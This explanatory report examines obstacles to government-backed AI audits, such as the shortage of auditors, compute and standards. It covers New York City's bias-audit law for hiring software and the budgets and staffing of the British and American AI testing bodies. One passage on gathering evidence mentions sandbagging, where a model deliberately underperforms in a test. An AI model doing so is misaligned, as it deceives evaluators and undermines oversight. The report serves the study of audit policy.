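# Obstacles to government-backed AI audits: too few auditors, too little computing power and no agreed standards

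## What a government-backed AI audit is and what it needs

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the company that makes it, against stated claims, rules or standards, and it ends in a reported finding. A government-backed audit is one that a public body carries out, requires, endorses or pays for. The companies that build AI systems now do most of the checking themselves, so users, insurers and regulators have to take the results largely on trust. Many governments would like them to have more reliable evidence.

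Such an audit needs four things, all in short supply: skilled people, computing power to run tests ("compute"), information about the system, and a standard, which is an agreed written specification of what to test, how to test it or what counts as adequate.

### Audits, evaluations, internal reviews and licences

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, found that people in the field often use "audit" interchangeably with "evaluation", "impact assessment", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (testing a system by trying to make it misbehave). *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (August 2026) found that AI auditing still had no clear mandate, and contrasted it with aerospace, where auditors work within a highly structured regime.

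Existing definitions of an AI audit centre on comparison. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines an audit as a comparison of a product's actual behaviour with clearly stated expectations. There is less agreement on what to compare. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes narrow audits, which feed a system varied inputs and study the outputs, from broad ones, which examine how a company governs its development work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) should look at the whole company, because a company with a well-behaved flagship product can also have a riskier model that only its staff use.

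An evaluation is narrower than an audit and tests only what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give the model a hundred hacking exercises and count how many it solves. An auditor uses that count as evidence and also checks whether the company's own safety policy allowed it to release a model with that score, whether the company ran its tests as it described them, and whether the promised safeguards are switched on.

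An internal review can cover all of those questions, but the reviewers work for the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a chief audit executive who draws up a yearly plan for the board to approve. Its sample plan sets aside 100 days for checking how the company tests its models' hacking abilities. Insiders see more than outsiders do, and their findings sometimes lead to changes. Amazon dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Still, companies rarely publish such findings, and *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), warns that firms may judge themselves more gently than outsiders would. The agency's full report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), uses the word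 "audit" only for independent evaluations.

Auditors vary in how independent they are of the company they audit, and the usual labels miss some of these differences. Auditors speak of first-party audits (by the company's own staff), second-party audits (by its contractors) and third-party audits (by outsiders). But Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, count an audit as third-party only if the auditor has no contract with the target, whereas Raji, Xu and colleagues include independent firms engaged for the purpose. A workable compromise is to ask that auditors neither work for the company nor do business with it beyond the audit. The definition matters because the label has commercial value. When the hiring-software firm pymetrics advertised a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", many researchers protested in an open letter because the firm had funded the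 study and several of its employees were co-authors.

A licence is an authority's permission to sell or operate something. An authority may use an audit to decide whether to grant a licence, but the audit itself does not give permission. When the US Food and Drug Administration examines a medical AI tool before it reaches the market, the examination is an audit and the permission to sell is the licence.

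### Three ways for a government to back audits

A government can do the work itself. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), have both tested frontier models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed. Strictly speaking, this is evaluation, which provides evidence for an audit. Government testers also miss problems. Raji and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. When it did, it found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

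A government can instead require companies to be audited by private auditors. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, and New York City has a similar law for hiring software. A public body can also require audits through its purchasing rules, which apply only to companies that want its business. Private auditors then do most of the work, but the government still has to decide who qualifies as an auditor, what the audit must cover and what happens after a bad result.

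A government can also leave audits voluntary and make them easier by paying for training, lending compute, supplying test data, offering prizes, or accrediting auditors. In the United States, the proposed VET Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 took this voluntary approach, and the White House accord of 2026 gave outside auditing a different kind of official backing.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, roughly as in finance. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to match the industry's pace, and that putting all oversight in one institution concentrates power. A purely private system, however, would have nobody to set minimum requirements or punish negligent auditors. The argument is reasonable, but several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably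 gain from a larger private market. The government would also still need its own experts, because an agency will have trouble judging an audit if it cannot judge the model.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a company says its new model cannot reliably help anyone carry out novel cyberattacks, and that it followed its own safety rules before release. An auditor must do six things to check both claims.

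To set the scope of an audit, the auditor decides which systems, risks and claims to examine, and against what criteria. This requires a standard, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for frontier systems that were detailed enough to use. An auditor can use the company's own policy instead, but then companies with vaguer policies get easier audits. Setting the scope also requires experienced people, because a company can fully meet a narrow commitment that doesn't cover a serious risk.

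The auditor needs access to the model itself, preferably also to a version without its safety filters, and to the test logs, incident reports and records of who approved the release. Staff interviews help show whether people follow the written procedures. Lawyers have to agree on confidentiality before the auditor receives any of this information.

To gather evidence, specialists attack the model, repeat a sample of the company's own tests and read its files. They have to confirm that they are testing the model customers use, and look for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. This stage of the audit requires the most skilled labour and computing power. Auditors run long tests many times, often in parallel, and run them again if a result is surprising. Few firms employ experts in all of AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, let alone biological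 weapons, so a lead auditor may have to hire subcontractors.

An audit requires **judgement** about whether the evidence supports the claims. For example, someone must decide whether a model that completes part of a difficult attack has given "reliable help". A good standard leaves less room for argument, and experienced people must decide the remaining cases. The company can correct factual errors but can't negotiate the conclusion.

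In the report, the auditor describes the scope, anything left out and why, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the recommended repairs, and how much confidence readers should place in the results. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, receives the full report, and the public may get a summary. At this stage, the auditor needs the right to disclose information, which a restrictive contract can take away.

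**Follow-up** means checking whether the company made the repairs and whether the finding still holds. AI companies change their systems so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Follow-up therefore needs people and access long after the report is out, and somebody with the power to make the company cooperate.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit of one system, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit would cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight would cost several million dollars a year. They call these loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

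Other writers divide the process differently. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a seven-stage scheme by Ojewale and colleagues that starts with discovering that an AI system exists and ends with "audit advocacy", meaning publicity that presses for change. The scheme suits journalists and campaigners, who have no contract with the company and are not given its files.

### Black-box and white-box access

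With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and see its outputs, which is about what an ordinary customer can do. White-box access also lets the auditor see the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, the values that pass through its layers as it handles an input. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also include the freedom to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further to see how it behaves. Grey-box access lies in between. An auditor might see, for example, the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. "Outside-the-box" access, as Casper and colleagues call it, covers documents, source code, training data and the company's own test results.

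Definitions of white-box access also vary. Brundage and colleagues include training data, while Casper and colleagues do not, so readers of a report that uses only the term "white-box" can't tell whether the auditor saw the training data.

Auditors with only black-box access cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. They also cannot examine the parts of the system separately. If a dangerous question gets a harmless answer, they cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter caught the reply. A developer who knows the test questions can also patch those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues compare black-box auditing to judging software without reading or changing its source code. Auditors with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure,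 and can fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit. Querying a system gives concrete evidence about it, works on any kind of model and is easy to repeat. This position is compatible with the view that a rigorous audit needs more access. The disagreement is more with developers. Casper and colleagues cite a 2021 Google submission to the European Union, which maintained that methods such as input/output auditing would always be better than direct access to source code.

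Companies have good reason to be cautious, because a thief who obtains the weights can run the model without any of its safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run whatever analysis they like on the model without being able to copy it. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access in December 2025. Experiments are needed to determine how much deeper access adds in practice.

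### Where the list of obstacles comes from

Auditors were describing most of these shortages before ChatGPT existed. In the first comprehensive scan of the field, published in 2022, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 individuals at 189 organisations who audited algorithms or did closely related work. They interviewed ten leading figures, used the interviews to help design a survey, and sent it to contacts at all 189 organisations. They received 152 replies, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Ninety of the respondents were in the United States, while Africa, Asia and South America had one auditor each. Many of the percentages for auditors are based on about 45 people, so they give only a rough picture of a young profession.

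Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. "There are literally no standards," said an internal audit lead at a social media company. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, but only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Client contracts often forbade them from sharing more.

The main obstacles auditors named were companies' reluctance to be audited and cost. Several interviewees blamed the reluctance on legal advice, since a company that has never looked for discrimination in its software can more easily deny knowing about it. Even when companies agreed to an audit, about 65% of auditors had no commitment from the company to fix what they found within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the company never made. No in-house auditor reported lacking necessary data or technical access, but 58% of contractors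 and half of the third-party auditors did.

Of all survey respondents, 95% wanted the law to require audits, but they disagreed about whether it should cover every AI system or only high-stakes ones. Accrediting auditors was much less popular, and 75 people ranked it last among the regulatory priorities, perhaps because they feared side effects. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended considering accreditation but acknowledged that it could become a rubber stamp or exclude journalists and community groups.

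Compute does not appear in the survey's table of unmet needs, but it was on the official list two years later. The auditors surveyed mostly examined systems such as hiring tools and credit models, which probably take little computing power to run.

That list came from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. In April 2023 it asked the public 34 questions about AI accountability and received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals. Of the roughly 175 organisations that replied, 48% were from industry, 37% were advocacy groups and 15% were research bodies. *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem*, NTIA's March 2024 report, lists the obstacles in one short passage: too small a workforce, inadequate access to data and compute, inadequate funding, incomplete standardisation, and the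 danger that auditors become captive to the clients who pay them.

NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) reports that Anthropic, itself an AI developer, told the agency that the talent for red-teaming was in private AI laboratories. NTIA found that compute was concentrated in the largest companies and a few elite universities. It wanted federal money for training, test data and compute, and recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed.

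The list summarises opinions. NTIA did not count auditors or estimate what an audit would cost, and some of its witnesses had an interest in the answer. The software company Databricks, for example, argued that the field was too immature for mandatory third-party audits. But the Mozilla Foundation, which wanted more independent auditing, had also warned European regulators that few organisations were ready to do it. The shortage is probably real, since organisations that want opposite policies both describe it.

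Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected on the day the NTIA report was published. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she argued that American policy should encourage businesses to hire AI developers and engineers, not more auditors and lawyers. She preferred voluntary frameworks, which she considered quicker to adapt. Her point about hiring has some force, because people who can audit AI systems well could often be building them instead. But her argument about where that talent should go still assumes that it is scarce.

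NTIA also saw that easing one obstacle can worsen another. Strict independence rules disqualify people who have worked for the industry, including many of those who understand the systems. Looser rules would produce more auditors but perhaps worse audits. The agency hoped that certification programmes would help, but warned that making the credentials too hard to get would further reduce the number of auditors.

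## New York City's audit law for hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. The city introduced the requirement without an agreed technical standard, whereas the European Union has waited for one with its own AI rules. The city also did not require auditors to be accredited.

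### Who needs an audit, and who may do one

The duty falls on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool. Most employers lease these tools from software companies ("vendors"). The law places no duties on vendors, mainly because few are based in the city.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, such as a recruiter's judgement. An employer who gives a CV-scoring tool 30% of the weight and an interview 40% therefore needs no audit, but a competitor who uses the same software with those weights swapped does.

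A covered employer must have the tool audited every year by an independent auditor. The rule disqualifies anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. It does not require auditors to have any particular training or experience. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, so these are not third-party audits in the strict sense that Costanza-Chock and colleagues use.

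Before using the tool, employers must post a summary of the latest audit on the jobs section of their website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and the number of people whose group is unknown. Employers do not have to send the audit to the city, which keeps no public register. They must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, but they do not have to offer any other way to apply.

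### The impact ratio

The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who get through to the next stage. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

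Suppose a tool screens 400 applicants for an office job, with these invented results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 44 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 100 | 44 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Black women | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.72 |

Overall, the selection rate is 47% for men and 40% for women, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio between Black and white applicants is also 0.85. The rule requires auditors to compare applicants by sex, by race, and by sex and race combined, and the low figure for Black women appears only in the combined comparison.

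American regulators have a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves a closer look. The 0.72 in the example would fail it. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The employer has to publish the 0.72 and can then go on using the tool without changing anything. The Department's own worked example, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and no consequence follows. (Only twelve Asian women are in the example, and one more high score among them would have raised the ratio to 0.44.)

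The law's supporters expected publicity to lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to switch to fairer ones. But other discrimination laws still apply, so an employer who publishes a bad ratio may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Few employers published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. The employers were a random sample from a list mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to half an hour on each, about as long as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

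That 5% is not a compliance rate, because nobody outside these companies knows how many of them use a tool the law covers. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but can't show that another has not. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, so the result may not hold for shops and warehouses.

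The researchers emailed the employers to check whether they had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to for New York jobs, which is arguably a small success for the law.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break that rule. Several auditors also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had published a report with ratios below 0.8 but took it down before the students began their search.

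Wright and colleagues suspect that lawyers are responsible for some of this silence. They argue that a discrimination suit can cost an employer much more than the city's fines, which are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation. Comparing the penalties doesn't fully support this argument, since the one federal settlement over hiring software that they cite was for $365,000. But employers had little reason to expect a fine from the city. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues still knew of no enforcement action under the law.

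### What the published audits are worth

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is a share of audits, so it can be much higher than the other study's nine in 386, which is a share of individual ratios. A full audit can contain more than twenty ratios, so a small share of low ones can be spread over many audits.

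Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. If the invented example included another 40 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 80 out of 240, or 33%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.71. If the tool selected all 40 instead, women would have a higher selection rate than men. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They concede that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed the same mix as among the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

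Some audits have little to do with the tool. The rule lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Others used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Even an audit based on real records may include few records from the employer that posts it, because employers that use the same tool can pool their data.

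*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. One auditor told them that the guidance barely mentions how to sample the data, so somebody acting in bad faith could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results". The Department also changed the formula for scoring tools while it was writing the rules, replacing the average with the median, which caused delays and extra work.

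Getting the data was often harder than analysing it. Vendors held the records but had no duty to hand them over, and some auditors ran into non-disclosure agreements between vendor and client. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Clients sometimes had no records of applicants' sex or race. One assumed that half its applicants were women, since about half the American population is. Auditors also reported that people in the field still guessed applicants' race from their names, although the city prohibits it.

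The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some advised clients on how to fix a biased tool and saw no conflict with independence, while others thought an auditor should give no advice at all. Employers' own staff did some of the early audits, on the grounds that another department counted as independent.

### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the Department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

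The Department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the Department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Even with a working helpline, few applicants would know they had grounds for complaint, because they can't see how much weight an employer gives to a score.

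The Department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data. City staff had not used their formal workbook for such checks or consulted the city's technology office, though both were available. The 32 companies came from Cornell researchers' and the ACLU's lists of employers that had already published audits. They were therefore some of the employers that had done most to comply, and neither count covers employers that published nothing.

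Sources disagree on whether the Department could have looked for the rest without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the Department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed. The Department's reply favours the Comptroller's reading, since the Department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints.

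### What the city has changed since

The Department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt report that the Department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because most of the test complaints never reached the Department.

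WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to its clients, reports that the mayor has given the Department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how algorithmic decision-making tools affect employees. These steps may lead to more investigations, but none of them changes who needs an audit or sets a pass mark.

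### Why so few audits appeared

There is little sign that employers looked for an auditor and failed to find one, as they would have if a shortage had held them back. Nearly all the employers who answered the Cornell survey said they didn't need an audit, and the auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues described clients who asked whether an audit was worth the money. Other clients bought an audit but didn't publish it. Gerchick and colleagues found only eleven audit firms, three of which produced 56% of the reports, but weak demand would also produce a market that small.

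Loopholes and weak enforcement explain the low numbers better. While the Department was writing its rules, civil-society groups warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and it stayed. Some of the 23 employers who said the law did not apply to them were no doubt right, but nobody can tell which until the Department inspects their hiring processes. Wright and colleagues propose closing the loophole by covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result.

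The lack of standards harmed the quality of the audits more than it reduced their number. An agreed method could have ruled out random scores and required auditors to show how much the missing data might change the result. It would not have made vendors hand over their records, because the law would have to require that of them directly.

Low demand has also left the supply of auditors untested. New York has many thousands of employers, and eleven firms might not be enough if the Department began to enforce the law strictly.

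## Staff and money at the American and British government testing bodies

A government that does its own testing doesn't rely, as New York does, on auditors whom employers choose and pay, but it has to compete with AI companies for skilled staff. The United States and Britain each set up a testing body in 2023. Both do evaluations, not full audits, and neither can force a company to hand over a model. The British body now has about eight times as much money as the American one.

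### How the two bodies began

UK AISI grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) says its new remit is national security and no longer includes its earlier work on subjects such as bias and freedom of speech.

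CAISSI also began as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign models. Its present name dates from 2026 and includes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

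NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre's current mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre must also defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual duty for a body that tests American companies' products.

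### Two budgets

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, says UK AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Transformer counted $15 million for the American centre because it included half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

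The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the second of which ended in September, so the centre is probably back to $10 million.

Several people in Washington want to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more money. The president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for it. In the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee allows. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this money the centre could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". A draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of its drafters, has said that the centre probably needs close to that amount every year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*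 page. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked for the centre to get more money.

Meanwhile, the rest of NIST has been shrinking. The agency lost more than 700 positions in the year after Trump returned to office, its officials said in CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The Information Technology Laboratory, which works on AI testing methods and standards alongside CAISI, lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. CAISI is a separate unit, so these were not its testers, but its mandate requires it to write guidelines with the rest of NIST. The laboratory's director said that emerging technologies would still have top priority for resources, so AI work may have suffered less than other work.

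### What $10 million buys

In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated what the centre would need to carry out its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Those tasks are to bring experts into government, build tests and standards, run the tests on new models and share the results.

The estimate starts from a salary of $195,200. IFP multiplies this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, a ratio based on NIST's own accounts, and arrives at about $350,000 a year per technical employee. It then adds 10% to the staff bill for further overheads. On top of that subtotal it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for compute. The whole budget is therefore:

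budget = staff costs × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) ≈ staff costs × 1.30

With $10 million, the centre can spend about $7.7 million on staff, which pays for 22 people, including managers and support staff. About $680,000 is left for compute. If it bought no compute, hired no contractors and had no further overheads, it could employ 28. The same sum for the other budgets under discussion gives these results:

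| Annual budget | Origin of the figure | Staff | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Current allocation | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million | 2026 funding including the loan | 33 | $1.0 million |
| $20 million | House ceiling | 44 | $1.4 million |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" centre | 57 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" centre | 185 | $5.7 million |
| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act | 220 | $6.8 million |

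The "limited" centre is the smallest version IFP thinks would still contribute meaningfully to the plan. It would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write basic standards, but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. The current allocation is less than half of what this version needs.

The "equipped" centre could carry out the whole plan for $84 million. Its biggest expense would be building tests and standards, at $24.6 million. Tracking the field and running the tests would cost $13.7 million, sharing findings and working with industry and other countries $10.2 million, and bringing frontier expertise into government $3.5 million. The rest would go to support staff, overheads, contracts and compute.

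The estimate gives a useful order of magnitude, but some of its assumptions are doubtful. IFP applies one salary to everybody, which it admits overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. It also expects that a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update, freeing the engineers who built it for other work. Recent results suggest that tests become outdated sooner. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. By July 2026 the two best models were completing the attack in six and seven attempts out of ten, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Once most leading models pass a test, engineers have to build a harder one to measure the differences between them.

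The 8% for compute may also be too low. In the same assessment, the testers gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 ten attempts at the network, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Testing one model on this one task could therefore use up to a billion tokens.

IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of total government spending that Britain puts into its testing body. This comparison is weaker than the rest because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a larger budget.

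### Pay and hiring rules

In December 2025 the American centre advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. The upper figure was the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington that year, and IFP took its salary figure from that scale. NIST can pay more through special appointments for senior scientists, and IFP thinks it will have to do so for research leads to compete with industry.

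UK AISI pays most of its technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* advertisement for researchers. These salaries combine ordinary civil service pay with a "technical allowance". At the highest level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The government also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension. The advertised role is outside the usual pay framework for digital jobs in government because it requires specialised knowledge.

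The British body has not outgrown the American one by offering higher salaries. At $1.30 to the pound, its top salary is about $189,000, slightly less than the top of the American range, and its lowest, about $85,000, is well below the American minimum. However, CAISI hires in a harder market, since its staff work in Washington or San Francisco, where several of the leading AI companies have their offices.

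NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* notice limited applications to American citizens, which ruled out the many foreign researchers who work at American AI companies and universities. Candidates had to apply through the federal jobs website with a résumé of no more than two pages, and reviewers would ignore anything after the second page. They also had to list the hours worked in each earlier job to get credit for it. The vacancy closed on 29 December, ten days after the date on the notice. CAISI has other ways to bring people in, including guest researcher arrangements, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* page.

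UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsors their visas. Applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. Some jobs need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and more than ten for the highest level. Newly arrived foreigners therefore can't do all of the work. The institute also takes people on secondment from other employers.

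Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It attributes this to a structure that lets it "operate like a startup". Its job advertisements promise early access to unreleased models, "ample compute", the chance to publish, and contact with the prime minister's AI adviser, which presumably matter to researchers who take a pay cut to work in government. The advertisements give no figure for the compute, so it is hard to tell how much work it would support.

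That number and Transformer's staff ratio together suggest that CAISSI has a few dozen people, roughly what the IFP formula gives for $15 million. Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

Even the British body is growing more slowly than the industry it tests. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that Wallich, who runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers, thinks staff and investment at public institutions do not keep pace with private AI development. Fellowships like his can make hiring easier. He and a colleague at UK AISI also developed a course that has trained more than 400 civil servants, but it teaches only a basic understanding of frontier AI, which isn't enough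 to test a model.

### Two directors lost in four months

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The centre has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST does the job alongside his own.

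Burns's case shows how politics can worsen a shortage of experts. Most people who know frontier models well learned about them at one of a handful of companies. If candidates can lose the job because of where they used to work, the pool shrinks further, and others may hesitate to apply.

The White House has also taken more control of the centre's work. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White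 House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

Critics of this arrangement fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A testing body with more staff and less independence might produce better evidence for the government but be less useful to everyone else, who would have to trust the White House to disclose unfavourable findings.

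The centre had little influence where it was. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested the Anthropic models only days before they went offline. Transformer found that the test results had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

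### What CAISSI stopped publishing

NIST lists several documents published since the summer, so the Associated Press's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad.

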